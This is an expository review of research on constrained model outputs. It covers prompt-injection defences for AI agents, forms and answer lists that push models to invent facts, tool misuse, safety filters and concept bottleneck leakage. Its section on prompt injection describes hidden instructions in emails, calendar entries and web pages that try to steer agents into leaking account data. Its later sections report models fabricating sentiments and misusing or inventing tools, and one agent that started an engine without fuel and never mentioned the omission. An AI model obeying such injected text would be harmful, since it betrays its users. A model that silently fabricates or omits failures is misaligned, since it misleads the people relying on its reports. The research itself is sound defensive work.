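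Ray measured this loss but did not trace its cause. One possible explanation is that the theorem covers a single correct string of tokens, whereas Ray's test accepted any entry with the right details, regardless of spacing or field order. A mask that forces one layout may exclude the correct strings that the model was most likely to write. The model could then still give the right duration, but would have to write it in an unfamiliar way. Designers who want the theorem's protection have to allow every form of a correct answer that the model is likely to use.

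Other small models benefited from masking, including one that Ray tested. In Chavan (2026), *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, masking gave five small models perfectly valid output on 14 tasks and corrected mistakes such as writing a price as text instead of a number. But it could not supply a missing step. One model had to search the web and then send an email, but it only searched, which the schema (the formal description of the required fields) allowed. Another sent an email whose body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

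### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

Models recover most of the lost accuracy if they reason freely before they have to use the format. A model produces each token from the text before it, so it can use intermediate results only if it has already worked them out. Requests for a format tend to shorten this work. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of formatted answers were shorter than the same model's free answers, typically by about 160 tokens. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the format made the text much shorter or much longer.

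One solution is to use the model twice, first to answer in ordinary language and then to put the answer into the format. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before giving a formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and reduced it in 11. The amount of hidden thinking depended mainly on how hard the question was, and hardly any of it concerned the format. The two-step method is more reliable but roughly doubles the number of tokens, and neither method fully solved the problem for writing.

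A model can also reason freely and format its answer in a single run. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), the model writes freely until it produces the marker that normally ends its text. The software then turns on the mask, and the model adds a short formatted answer. An earlier version also turned on the mask at any opening curly bracket, which sometimes interrupted the reasoning. On the last-letter task, one model got 28% right when it had to reason inside JSON and 70.3% with the delayed mask.

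This method also comes close to meeting the theorem's conditions, since the mask no longer affects the reasoning. But it rules out the exhaustive testing that a closed vocabulary can allow, because nobody can list everything a model might write while reasoning freely. The mask still applies to the final answer, so a model could describe the woman's exhaustion accurately in its reasoning and then have to report shortness of breath.

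### Fixed menus and plans as a defence

Limiting a model's output can also protect it from attackers. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read email or make payments. If someone hides an instruction in an email or a web page, the agent may follow it as though it came from the user. This is called prompt injection, and no known method of training a model or filtering its inputs reliably prevents it.

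In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose limiting what an agent can do after it has read untrusted text. The strictest design restricts the agent to a menu of actions. A customer-service agent, for example, might be able only to show a customer's last order, open the password settings or open the payment settings. A hidden instruction to email the customer database would fail because the menu contains no such action. The results of the agent's actions also never go back to the model, so any instructions hidden in them cannot reach it.

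In a more flexible design, the agent fixes its plan before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent plans to read the calendar and then email the schedule to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can still change the email's contents.

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns the plan into a computer program. One model writes the program from the user's request. A second model, which has no tools, processes untrusted text when the program calls for it, and the software that runs the program controls where the resulting data may go. In such designs, the planning model can refer to a piece of text by name, such as "the address found in the email", without reading it.

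Some tasks require the planning model to know what the untrusted text contains. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) uses a closed vocabulary for this. A model without tools reads the text and can pass on only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. In the paper's shopping agent, each customer review becomes two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and for its relevance. A bug-fixing agent receives a bug's category, file and line numbers instead of the original report. The paper also limits the length of lists, because a long enough series of numbers could spell out a message.

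None of the test attacks succeeded against the protected agents. The defence works because two scores cannot convey an instruction, but they cannot convey a reviewer's warning that the product catches fire either. The method also cannot detect lies, so a fake review can still earn a score of 10. *SPA* (2026) describes a similar design that tells the model without tools to report explicitly when it cannot complete its task, if the schema provides a way to do so. The planner then receives a failure report instead of a guess.

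### What a proof of security covers

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses computer-checked proofs to establish what such defences guarantee. In one example, an agent looks up a user's account number and then summarises an email. The email contains a hidden instruction to visit an attacker's website with the account number in the web address. The defence is a monitor that removes the agent's web access as soon as the agent opens the email.

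Dongol compares each agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys hidden instructions. An agent counts as secure if it leaks nothing that the imaginary one would not. The main theorem is that an agent with a fixed plan is secure if, by the time it first reads untrusted text, the monitor has permanently removed every tool that a hidden instruction could use. The theorem assumes that each hidden instruction triggers a single action and that the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing.

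Timing can leak information, as it did for seL4. In another of Dongol's examples, the user approves the exact wording of a reply, and a hidden instruction tries to send private data instead. The monitor blocks this unless the data matches the approved reply, in which case the message goes out one step early. An attacker who sees the timing can therefore learn whether the data matches the reply.

The proofs show that users are protected from outsiders, but they do not show that the plan is good, because Dongol assumes a trustworthy planner. A monitor that blocks every action also counts as secure under this definition, so the agent's ability to do its job must be measured separately.

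### How much usefulness the defences cost

Early tests suggested that agents lose little usefulness when they follow a fixed plan. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of tasks for testing agents, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks and the agent remained useful. But Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. An agent can plan the others in advance. To pay a bill stored in a named file, for example, it must read the file and then send the money.

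Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks in which the agent cannot know every step beforehand. Each task includes a helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a checkout page may tell customers to log in first. The table shows results for agents that used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Defence | Tasks completed when there was no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text for the model | 55% | 28% |
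| DRIFT, which makes a plan but can approve changes to it | 30% | 0.8% |
| Tool Filter, which selects the tools before the task starts | 8% | 4% |
| CaMeL, which fixes the whole program in advance | 0% | 0% |

Tool Filter often removed tools that seemed irrelevant at the start but became necessary later. CaMeL also scored zero with every other model the researchers tried, which they attribute to its fixed program, but other factors may have contributed. The later study *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its tests on these tasks because CaMeL needs extensive security rules written for each set of tasks. Li and colleagues also told all the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, since many would otherwise stop and wait. In practice, asking the user would be sensible when a plan no longer fits.

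Checking each action against rules may let an agent complete more tasks than fixing its whole plan would. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), such checks reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed only one fewer task. However, the researchers applied the rules to recordings of earlier runs, and AgentDojo contains few of the changing tasks that caused the other defences to fail. The rules also missed attacks that used only legitimate values.

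Letting an agent revise its plan would make it more useful but also easier to attack. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an online service that has changed its address. An agent with a fixed plan may keep calling the old address and never finish, while an agent that reads the updated documentation to correct its plan may find a hidden instruction there. *Twin Agent* (2026) raises a similar concern about software engineering, where an agent must keep changing its approach as it sees the results of its work.

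Fixed security rules can be too strict and too loose at once. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* considers a rule that an agent may send money only to recipients named in the user's original request. The rule would block a legitimate payment to someone named only in a document the user asked the agent to read, but it would not stop a hidden instruction from increasing a payment to an approved recipient.

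## Language models when no permitted answer is true

When a fixed plan lacks a necessary step, the agent usually fails to finish its task, and someone can see that it failed. But a language model that has to pick from a list of answers can always pick one, even if none is true. Masking does not make a correct answer less likely if the format allows that answer, but the model cannot give a correct answer when the format allows only wrong ones.

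### Forms that ask for missing facts

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave 13 language models questions that nobody could answer from the material supplied. In the first set of tests, the models read a social media post with engagement figures, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. They then had to describe how people were reacting, so any specific answer was invented.

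The post and the question stayed the same while the answer format changed. In one version, the models wrote two to four sentences of prose. In another, they filled in a JSON form whose fields also accepted "insufficient evidence" or a blank. The last version accepted neither and required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction. The table shows how often each model invented an answer, usually across 40 trials.

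| Model | Free text | Form with an escape value | Form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
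| Four other open-weight models | 98–100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case. In free text, it nearly always said it had no information about the replies, and when the form offered an escape value, it chose that value every time. When the form had no escape value, it invented a reaction in all 40 trials. For example, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. Only the format had changed, so the format caused the inventions.

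Usman concludes more generally that forms cause models to invent things, but the other results support this less strongly. Most of the open-weight models already invented reactions in free text, which left little room for a form to make them worse.

Haiku and Opus mostly avoided inventing answers by declining to fill in the form. In all 40 trials, Haiku wrote a paragraph explaining why it could not fill in the fields honestly, and Opus refused in 39 of 53. A program that expects a completed form would treat such a reply as an error. This is inconvenient, but it alerts someone to the problem, whereas a made-up sentiment is stored in the database with the real ones.

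### Labels and free-text fields

The second set of tests used 20 customer-support tickets. Each included details such as the length of a phone call and the customer's earlier contacts, along with a note that nobody had transcribed the call. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing when it could answer in free text or use an escape value, but it invented something in every trial where it could do neither.

How often the model invented an answer depended on the type of field. It chose a customer sentiment from the fixed list in all 20 trials, for instance inferring "frustrated" from a high priority and three earlier contacts. It never made up a quotation, because that field accepted any text and it could write "no quote available". In the list of complaints, which required a minimum number of entries, it invented something in three trials. A closed list lets the model report missing information only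 if the designer adds a value for it.

When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly. Without a transcript, none of the Claude models invented anything. Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose, while Opus returned its own small form with the status "insufficient data" and a reason. Usman suggests training models to refuse as Opus did, since software can read the reply and pass it to a person.

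Telling a model not to guess did not reliably help. In an earlier version of the free-text test, an instruction not to infer sentiment reduced invented answers from 39% to 4%. The same instruction made no difference to four of six models, including GPT-5.5, when they had to fill in the form that had no escape value. If a company switches its chatbot from free text to structured output, an instruction that had reduced guessing could therefore stop working.

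### Escape values that go unused

Most models also invented answers when the form had an escape value. To rule out that they were just following the form loosely, Usman repeated the social media test on five open-weight models with constrained decoding. The constraints allowed "insufficient evidence" as a sentiment and blanks for the themes and the reaction. In about 200 trials, no model used any of these. Two models used the escape value 12 times in a field for how controversial the post was, but only after making up everything else.

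Usman takes this to mean that the models had noticed the escape value and would use it only where doing so had no downside. That is a lot to infer from 12 answers by two models, which may have found controversy harder to guess. A simpler explanation, that these five models rarely recognised that the evidence was missing, fits the table better. They had invented reactions in at least 82% of free-text trials, whereas GPT-5.5 and Opus recognised the gap and used the escape value. Adding an escape value to a form lets a model report missing evidence only if the model has already noticed the gap.

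These tests use invented posts and tickets because researchers can only be sure the facts are missing from cases they construct. The tests prove that a form can make a leading model replace an honest answer with a false one. They don't show how often real forms require facts that aren't there, and a rate from one subject may not apply to another. For example, Sonnet invented reactions to 90% of the posts but never invented a customer's feelings. The rates may also be different for the newer models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released since these tests. The differences among the three Claude models don't follow their size, which suggests that training matters a lot.

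### Multiple-choice questions with no correct option

In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied the same problem with exam questions. They asked models for sums such as 0 + 0, offered two wrong answers, such as 1 and 4, and told the models to reply only with A or B. They counted a reply as good if it pointed out that neither option was correct or gave the true sum.

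In trials where no option was correct, GPT-4o never rejected all the options, although it always chose correctly when one was right. A warning that the answer might not be listed raised its rejection rate to only 0.9%, but raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from almost zero to 99%. Some models chose an option even when the options were words such as "chair" and "apple".

Training could sharply reduce how often a model objected, or restore it. Qwen2-Math-7B objected in 99% of trials before it was trained on human preferences and in 16% after. DeepSeekMath-7B objected in 92% of trials before it was trained to follow instructions, in 12% after, and in 100% after further training on preferences.

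These models are now old, and the test partly measures how well a model follows instructions. A model that answers "A" when told to reply only with A or B might have rejected A if the instructions had allowed it. But someone who receives only the letter can't tell whether this is the case, so the answer is no safer to use.

Offering "none of the above" removes the conflict with the instruction, but models still chose it too rarely. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on a standard set of exam questions. Replacing a wrong option with "none of the above" hardly changed scores, but replacing the correct option lowered them by 30–50%. DeepSeek-V3's score dropped from 90.8% to 65.7%. Scores fell least in mathematics, probably because a model can calculate the answer and then see that it isn't listed. In subjects such as business ethics, a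 model has to compare the options, and one will usually look best even when none is correct.

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 68 medical questions in which the correct answer had been replaced with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this option was now correct. All six models scored lower than on the original questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%; both are reasoning models, which reason at length before answering. GPT-4o fell from 85% to 49% and Llama 3.3 70B from 81% to 43%.

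Bedi and colleagues see this as evidence that the models partly match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. The drop alone does not prove this, because people find such questions harder too. Tam and colleagues cite a study in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was correct. Whatever causes the drop, a doctor who used one of these models would get more wrong answers when the right diagnosis or treatment was missing from the list.

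### When no tool fits

An agent's tools are also a closed list, and choosing the wrong one can do more than produce a false statement. In one test, the small model Gemma-3-4B had to find the area of a triangle but had only a body-mass-index calculator. It used the calculator and entered the triangle's height as a person's height.

*The Format Tax* found that masking alone did little damage to reasoning, but warned against extending this result to tool choice, where a mask limits which answers the model can give as well as how it writes them. Lee (2026) tested tool choice in *Repair, Not Improvement*, using three small models in English and Korean. Each question came with ten tools, and the mask allowed only the ten names and "None". The mask made the models better at choosing a tool when one was suitable, but in four of the six combinations of model and language it made them worse at declining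 when none was. The smallest model correctly declined 65% of the English questions without the mask and 35.5% with it.

The theorem about masking does not rule this out, because a model answering freely can decline in many ways. If its answer would have begun with "Unfortunately", the mask blocks that word, and the most probable remaining option may be the name of a tool. In a follow-up analysis, Lee found that most of the damage from masking occurred when the model had assigned more than about 48% of the probability to forbidden tokens. Recording *Z*, the total probability of the allowed tokens, would therefore flag many of these cases.

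Training a model to reason can also make it worse at declining requests it cannot fulfil. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on requests that each needed a particular tool, but gave them either no tool or an irrelevant one. With no tool, Qwen2.5-7B invented one in 35% of cases. With an irrelevant tool, it misused that tool or invented another in 55%. After training that rewarded it for thinking and then using tools, these rates rose to 90% and 100%. The same training without the thinking step raised them only to 41% and 64%. Even training on mathematics problems, which involved no tools, made the model invent tools more often.

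In the medical test, by contrast, the two reasoning models handled missing answers best. The results may differ because reasoning helps a model work out an answer and compare it with the options, while training on tasks that always have a solution leads it to answer as if one always exists.

*Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes two other ways to fail. One model had to buy shares after researchers had removed the tool for placing orders. It called the missing tool anyway, then called it again once the researchers had restored it, which created a duplicate order. Another model had to refuel a car and start the engine, but had no tool for refuelling. It started the engine without adding fuel and didn't mention the omission. The same model asked how much fuel to add when the tool was available and the user had not given an amount, so it could handle uncertainty about a detail but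 could not report that its list of tools was incomplete.

Larger models have the problem too. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and refuse the other or ask for clarification, for example because a necessary tool is missing or two instructions conflict. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% right, and 13 models got fewer than half. Some agents realised too late that they should have stopped. For example, when asked to cancel a flight and rebook, they cancelled before finding that no suitable replacement existed.

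### Overusing "Other"

Models can also choose an escape value far too often. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had four AI systems label Bengali social media comments by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. If a comment was unclear, the systems were to answer "Other" for topic, "Neutral" for sentiment, and "No" for hatefulness and sarcasm. People labelled 500 of the comments using the same instructions.

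| Label | People | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: "Other" | 291 | 169 | 427 | 390 | 441 |
| Sentiment: "Neutral" | 316 | 173 | 446 | 460 | 470 |
| Hateful: "Yes" | 46 | 26 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Sarcastic: "Yes" | 35 | 33 | 12 | 2 | 7 |

ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok used the default labels much more than people did and found few of the hateful or sarcastic comments. They often agreed with each other, largely because they chose the same defaults. Claude used "Other" and "Neutral" less than people did, and it labelled 231 comments negative, while people labelled 90 negative. The counts don't show whether a system and a person chose the same label for the same comment, so a similar total doesn't prove accuracy.

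The instructions contributed to the problem by requiring "No" when hatefulness was unclear. This is a closed-world assumption because it treats missing evidence as evidence of absence. "Other" likewise covered both comments on an unlisted topic and comments whose topic was unclear. WHO's coding rules separate these two cases.

Separating "no" from "not documented" makes the labels more informative but harder to apply consistently. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) had models read hospital discharge summaries and mark 17 items "yes", "no" or "not documented". The same model often gave different answers when the prompt was reworded, and about 69% of these disagreements were between "no" and "not documented".

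The models also chose a reason for admission from 47 options. Catch-all categories made up 44% of the reasons chosen by a small version of GPT-5.4 and 26% of those chosen by the full version. Murin had no human labels for comparison, so the more specific answers may not have been more accurate. Still, the difference shows that a rise in "other" may come from a change of model rather than new kinds of patient.

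### Training a model to use an escape value

Training can make a model use an escape value more often, but the model may also use it where it doesn't apply. Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on questions with "none of the above" among the options. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. The option's wording also matters. Before such training, a similar model got 32% of these questions right when the option read "None of the above", but 13% when it read "Answer not found".

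Designers therefore need to test an escape value on cases that call for it and cases that don't. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) does this for forms that models fill in from documents. It counts a hallucination when the model enters a value that is not in the document, and an omission when the model leaves out a value that is. A single accuracy score would not show which mistake a model tends to make, and the two need opposite corrections.

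The evidence supports giving a model an escape value if that value has one clear meaning and the model can tell when it applies. If the model rarely notices missing evidence, it will not use the escape value. If the instructions make the escape value the default for anything difficult, the model may use it to avoid hard decisions. In either case, designers need another way to detect cases that the permitted answers do not cover.

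### Detecting unlisted cases with a separate check

Open-set recognition is the task of sorting items into known classes while rejecting items that belong to none of them. Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, describe the standard method. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, *z*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each known class *c* has a typical list, μ_c. The system finds the class most similar to the text,

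*s* = max over *c* of (μ_c · *z*),

and accepts that class only if *s* reaches a threshold.

Suppose a bank's assistant sorts requests into four kinds and rejects any request that scores below 0.7 for all of them. A question about a balance might score 0.9 for "balance" and be accepted. A request for a poem might score at most 0.3 for any kind and be rejected as unknown. A question about a frozen account could score 0.75 for "balance" and get the wrong response. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would prevent this, but the assistant would also reject more balance questions that are oddly worded.

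Erlygin and Zaytsev add an estimate of how likely the system is to be wrong, based on how close the text is to a boundary between classes and how ambiguous it is. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, this estimate scored 0.85 at detecting errors in sorting encyclopedia articles, 0.73 for requests to an assistant, and only 0.51 for identifying authors, where an unknown writer may have a style much like a known one. The same weakness would affect a coarse medical category, where a torn aorta might look so similar to other chest pain that the system accepts it with confidence.

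A related check looks inside a language model before it uses a tool. Malagnino, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *T-Lens*, observe that a model may be sure it needs a tool when none of the available ones fits, so measuring its uncertainty is not enough. They use words such as "irrelevant" and "unavailable", and their opposites, to find a pattern in the model's internal activity that indicates a poor fit. Their score adds three standardised measures,

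*s* = *z*(*u*) + *z*(*a*) + *z*(*e*),

where *u* is internal uncertainty, *a* is poor fit and *e* is uncertainty about the next token. If the score is too high, the system blocks the call.

On a standard set of tool-use tests, this method stopped 52% of the inappropriate calls and blocked 5% of the necessary ones. Using only uncertainty about the next token stopped 35% of the inappropriate calls. On another set of tests, the method stopped only 17%. Even with the better result, if 50 of every 1,000 calls were inappropriate, the method would stop 26 of them but also block about 48 of the 950 necessary calls. Nearly two in three blocked calls would then be false alarms, which may be acceptable for bank transfers but not for every web search.

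### Safety filters and unlisted harms

Companies use safety filters to block harmful requests to chatbots and harmful replies. Many filters learn from examples sorted into a fixed list of harms. According to *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), adding a category to such a filter requires new labels or more training.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a filter trained on categories of harm that include violence and self-harm. The paper presents the list as one company's policy, not a definition of harm, and advises anyone with a different policy to relabel the data and retrain the filter. The filter answers only yes or no, so it cannot report a harm outside its categories. It may block a request involving an unlisted harm if that harm resembles a listed one, but otherwise it will pass the request as safe.

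A filter may also protect poorly against a risk that is on its list. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested filters on risks taken from official safety policies and found that their performance varied widely by category, which suggests that developers had neglected some categories.

Newer filters read a written policy each time they run. *SingGuard* (2026) describes one with a default list of more than 80 specific risks, which an operator can shorten, expand or replace with new rules. If a new kind of fraud appears, the operator can describe it in a sentence and the filter can apply the rule without retraining.

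This makes the list easier to extend, but someone still has to notice what is missing. A filter may do well on a category absent from its training because the policy describes it, but it has no such help with a harm the policy omits. SingGuard must base every decision on a rule currently in force, so it would presumably let through anything the rules do not cover, even if the underlying model could recognise the danger. An operator could add a broad rule against anything likely to cause serious injury. Like a goal in ordinary language, this rule would cover harms nobody had listed but make the filter's decisions harder to check.

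## Systems that must reason through human-named concepts

People can read a safety filter's written policy, but not the neural network that applies it. Concept bottleneck models build human-named concepts into the network itself. The network first scores an input on each concept, then predicts from those scores alone. If the scores measure what their names suggest, people can see the reasons for a prediction and correct it using the same concepts.

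### How a concept bottleneck works

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing. The other was to identify 200 bird species in photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

The model has two parts. If *x* is the image, *g* turns it into concept scores and *f* turns the scores into a prediction:

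prediction = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

People have to label the training images with the concepts as well as the right answers. In the "joint" version, both parts learn together by minimising

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts,

where λ sets how much the concepts count. In the "independent" version, the parts learn separately, and *f* learns from the true concepts instead of *g*'s guesses.

Suppose a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur. She changes that one score, and *f* recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues found that correcting two concepts reduced the typical error on the X-rays from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. They simulated these corrections by copying in the true labels instead of having a radiologist make them, so the result shows what someone who never makes a mistake could achieve.

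The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy much. On the X-rays, the joint model's typical error before any correction was 0.42 grades, against 0.44 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the joint model got 19.9% wrong and the independent model 24.0%, against 17.5% for an ordinary network.

Named concepts also helped when the photographs' backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, such as the sky for all robins, then changed the pairings for the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% wrong and the joint model 48.2%. Many species share a wing colour, so the joint model had seen each colour against many backgrounds. The researchers caution that an arbitrary list of concepts might not have this benefit.

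When λ was very small, correcting one X-ray model's concept scores to their true values made its predictions slightly worse. The scores still had the concepts' names, but *f* had learned to use them for something else.

### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when concept scores carry information that the concepts themselves do not contain. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, using images of handwritten digits with every 4 and 5 removed. A network had to decide whether each digit was odd or even using only its scores for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true answer to both was always no, so the network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

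This was possible because the scores were probabilities. One digit might score 0.02 for "is a 4" and another 0.001, because the first looks slightly more like a 4. The second part of the network learned to use the information about shape in these differences. The researchers had trained the first part before introducing the odd-or-even task, so training had not rewarded it for encoding the answer. This is a small, real example of the re-encoding objection to confining an AI to known concepts.

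Leakage gets worse when the list lacks a concept that matters. In another experiment, the right answer was "yes" if at least two of three unrelated facts were true, but the list included only two of them. Those two determine the answer when they agree, but otherwise it depends on the third. A model using only the two listed facts could at best be right 75% of the time and score 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained network scored 0.999, which was possible only because its scores for the two listed facts also carried information about the third.

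Mahinpei and colleagues then added a spare, unlabelled slot to the network for the missing concept. The network did not reliably learn the concept in that slot, and the scores for the named concepts still leaked other information.

Leakage can mislead someone who relies on the concept names. If a model predicts Parkinson's disease from a score called "increased tremors", a doctor may conclude that tremors are strong evidence of the disease in these patients, even though the score is informative for some other reason. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) observes that leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly affect performance.

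### Measuring and reducing leakage

The simplest remedy is to round each score to yes or no, as in the "hard" bottleneck models described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). This removes the small differences that revealed the digits' shapes, but ten yes-or-no scores can still distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of image. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless yes-or-no concepts, chosen at random, captured a surprising amount about the digits.

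Researchers have also developed ways to measure leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes scores based on information theory, and *CBM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for these models, uses one of them. For a concept with true value *c* and predicted score *ĉ*, and a correct answer *y*, the leakage is

max(0, *I*(*ĉ*, *y*)/*H*(*y*) − *I*(*c*, *y*)/*H*(*y*)).

Here *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the answer, and *I* is how much of that uncertainty learning the concept removes. If knowing whether a patient really has bone spurs removed 20% of the uncertainty about the grade, and the model's bone-spur score removed 35%, the leakage would be 0.15.

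A low leakage score does not prove that the concepts explain the prediction. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model and 0.098 and 0.108 for two designs with richer concept representations. A fourth design scored 0.002, partly because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. These figures come from a single training run of each design.

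Another test gives the model useless concept labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffled the labels among the training images, so that a robin might get a crow's attributes, and retrained each model. A model that still identifies birds well must be using information other than the concepts' meanings. The paper's new design, which models how concepts depend on each other, showed no sign of leakage in this test or a second one. An older design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its final step could read the answer from finely graded concept scores. However, the tests used complete concept labels, and designers are most tempted to tolerate leakage when the list of concepts is incomplete.

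### Incomplete lists and deliberate leakage

LF-CBM is one of the "label-free" models, which reduce the need for people to label every image. A language model can suggest the concepts, and another model trained on images and text can score them, so long lists of concepts take much less work. But *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that label-free models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which implies that their lists omit something useful. They also depend on concepts that someone can put into words and that the scoring model can recognise, which rules out some specialised subjects.

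Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that designers should allow some leakage and control it. The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A model designed to prevent leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while a model with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed channels identified 73.3%.

Unnamed channels usually make a model harder to correct, because *f* can ignore the named concepts, as Koh and colleagues warned in 2020. Espinosa Zarlenga's solution penalizes the model during training for each wrong answer it gives when its named concepts are set to their true values. The model then has to use those values, and the unnamed channels supply information missing from the named list. With a strong penalty, correcting concepts improved accuracy even in models that had previously gained nothing from it. Scores for the named concepts were also about as accurate as in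 the leak-resistant model.

To check whether the two models used concepts in similar ways, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs that counted most towards each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, although the leaky model's five came from 522 inputs. Two leak-resistant models from separate training runs shared 4.5. Without the penalty, the overlap with the leaky model was 2.0.

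This is good evidence that a model can use unnamed information and still respond to corrections, but weaker evidence that people can understand the model. The extra 26 percentage points of accuracy come from information nobody has named, and 500 inputs that each have little effect can have a large effect together. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a leak-resistant model with the same list explains no more and makes many more mistakes.

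That argument is strong for identifying birds, where people can check the answer and mainly want accuracy. It is less convincing when people inspect a model to check whether it relies on something they would object to, such as a patient's race. If race is not on the list, the unnamed channels can carry it while the named scores may look reasonable. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but treats them as a problem of neural networks in general. A leak-resistant model would provide more protection here, but it would identify fewer than half the birds.

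### Chess concepts that people had not named

A list of human-named concepts may lack a concept because nobody added it or because people have never had it. Chess is convenient for studying the second case, since people have analysed it for centuries and computers play it far better than they do.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that a network's match with human concepts can get worse in its deeper layers. In a different program, which plays at grandmaster level, the early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but the deeper layers did so with only 50–65% accuracy.

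Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, and then tried to teach them. Before AlphaZero moves, it explores many possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rated lower, and looked for a pattern in the network's activity that was stronger throughout the better one. If *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's activity at the same step of the better and worse continuations, they searched for the sparsest list of weights *v* such that

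*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.

Researchers studying AlphaZero kept only patterns that passed two tests. A pattern had to be teachable, meaning another AI that lacked it improved faster after studying positions that illustrated it. It also had to be new, meaning it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in games between people.

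In one of the resulting puzzles, most players would attack the exposed black king with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and slowly brings its pieces to the other side of the board, even though this gives Black time to recover. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles of this kind, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then attempted more puzzles. The results suggest that they became better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose, and their comments showed that they understood and appreciated its plans. They learned from examples, without new words or a written definition.

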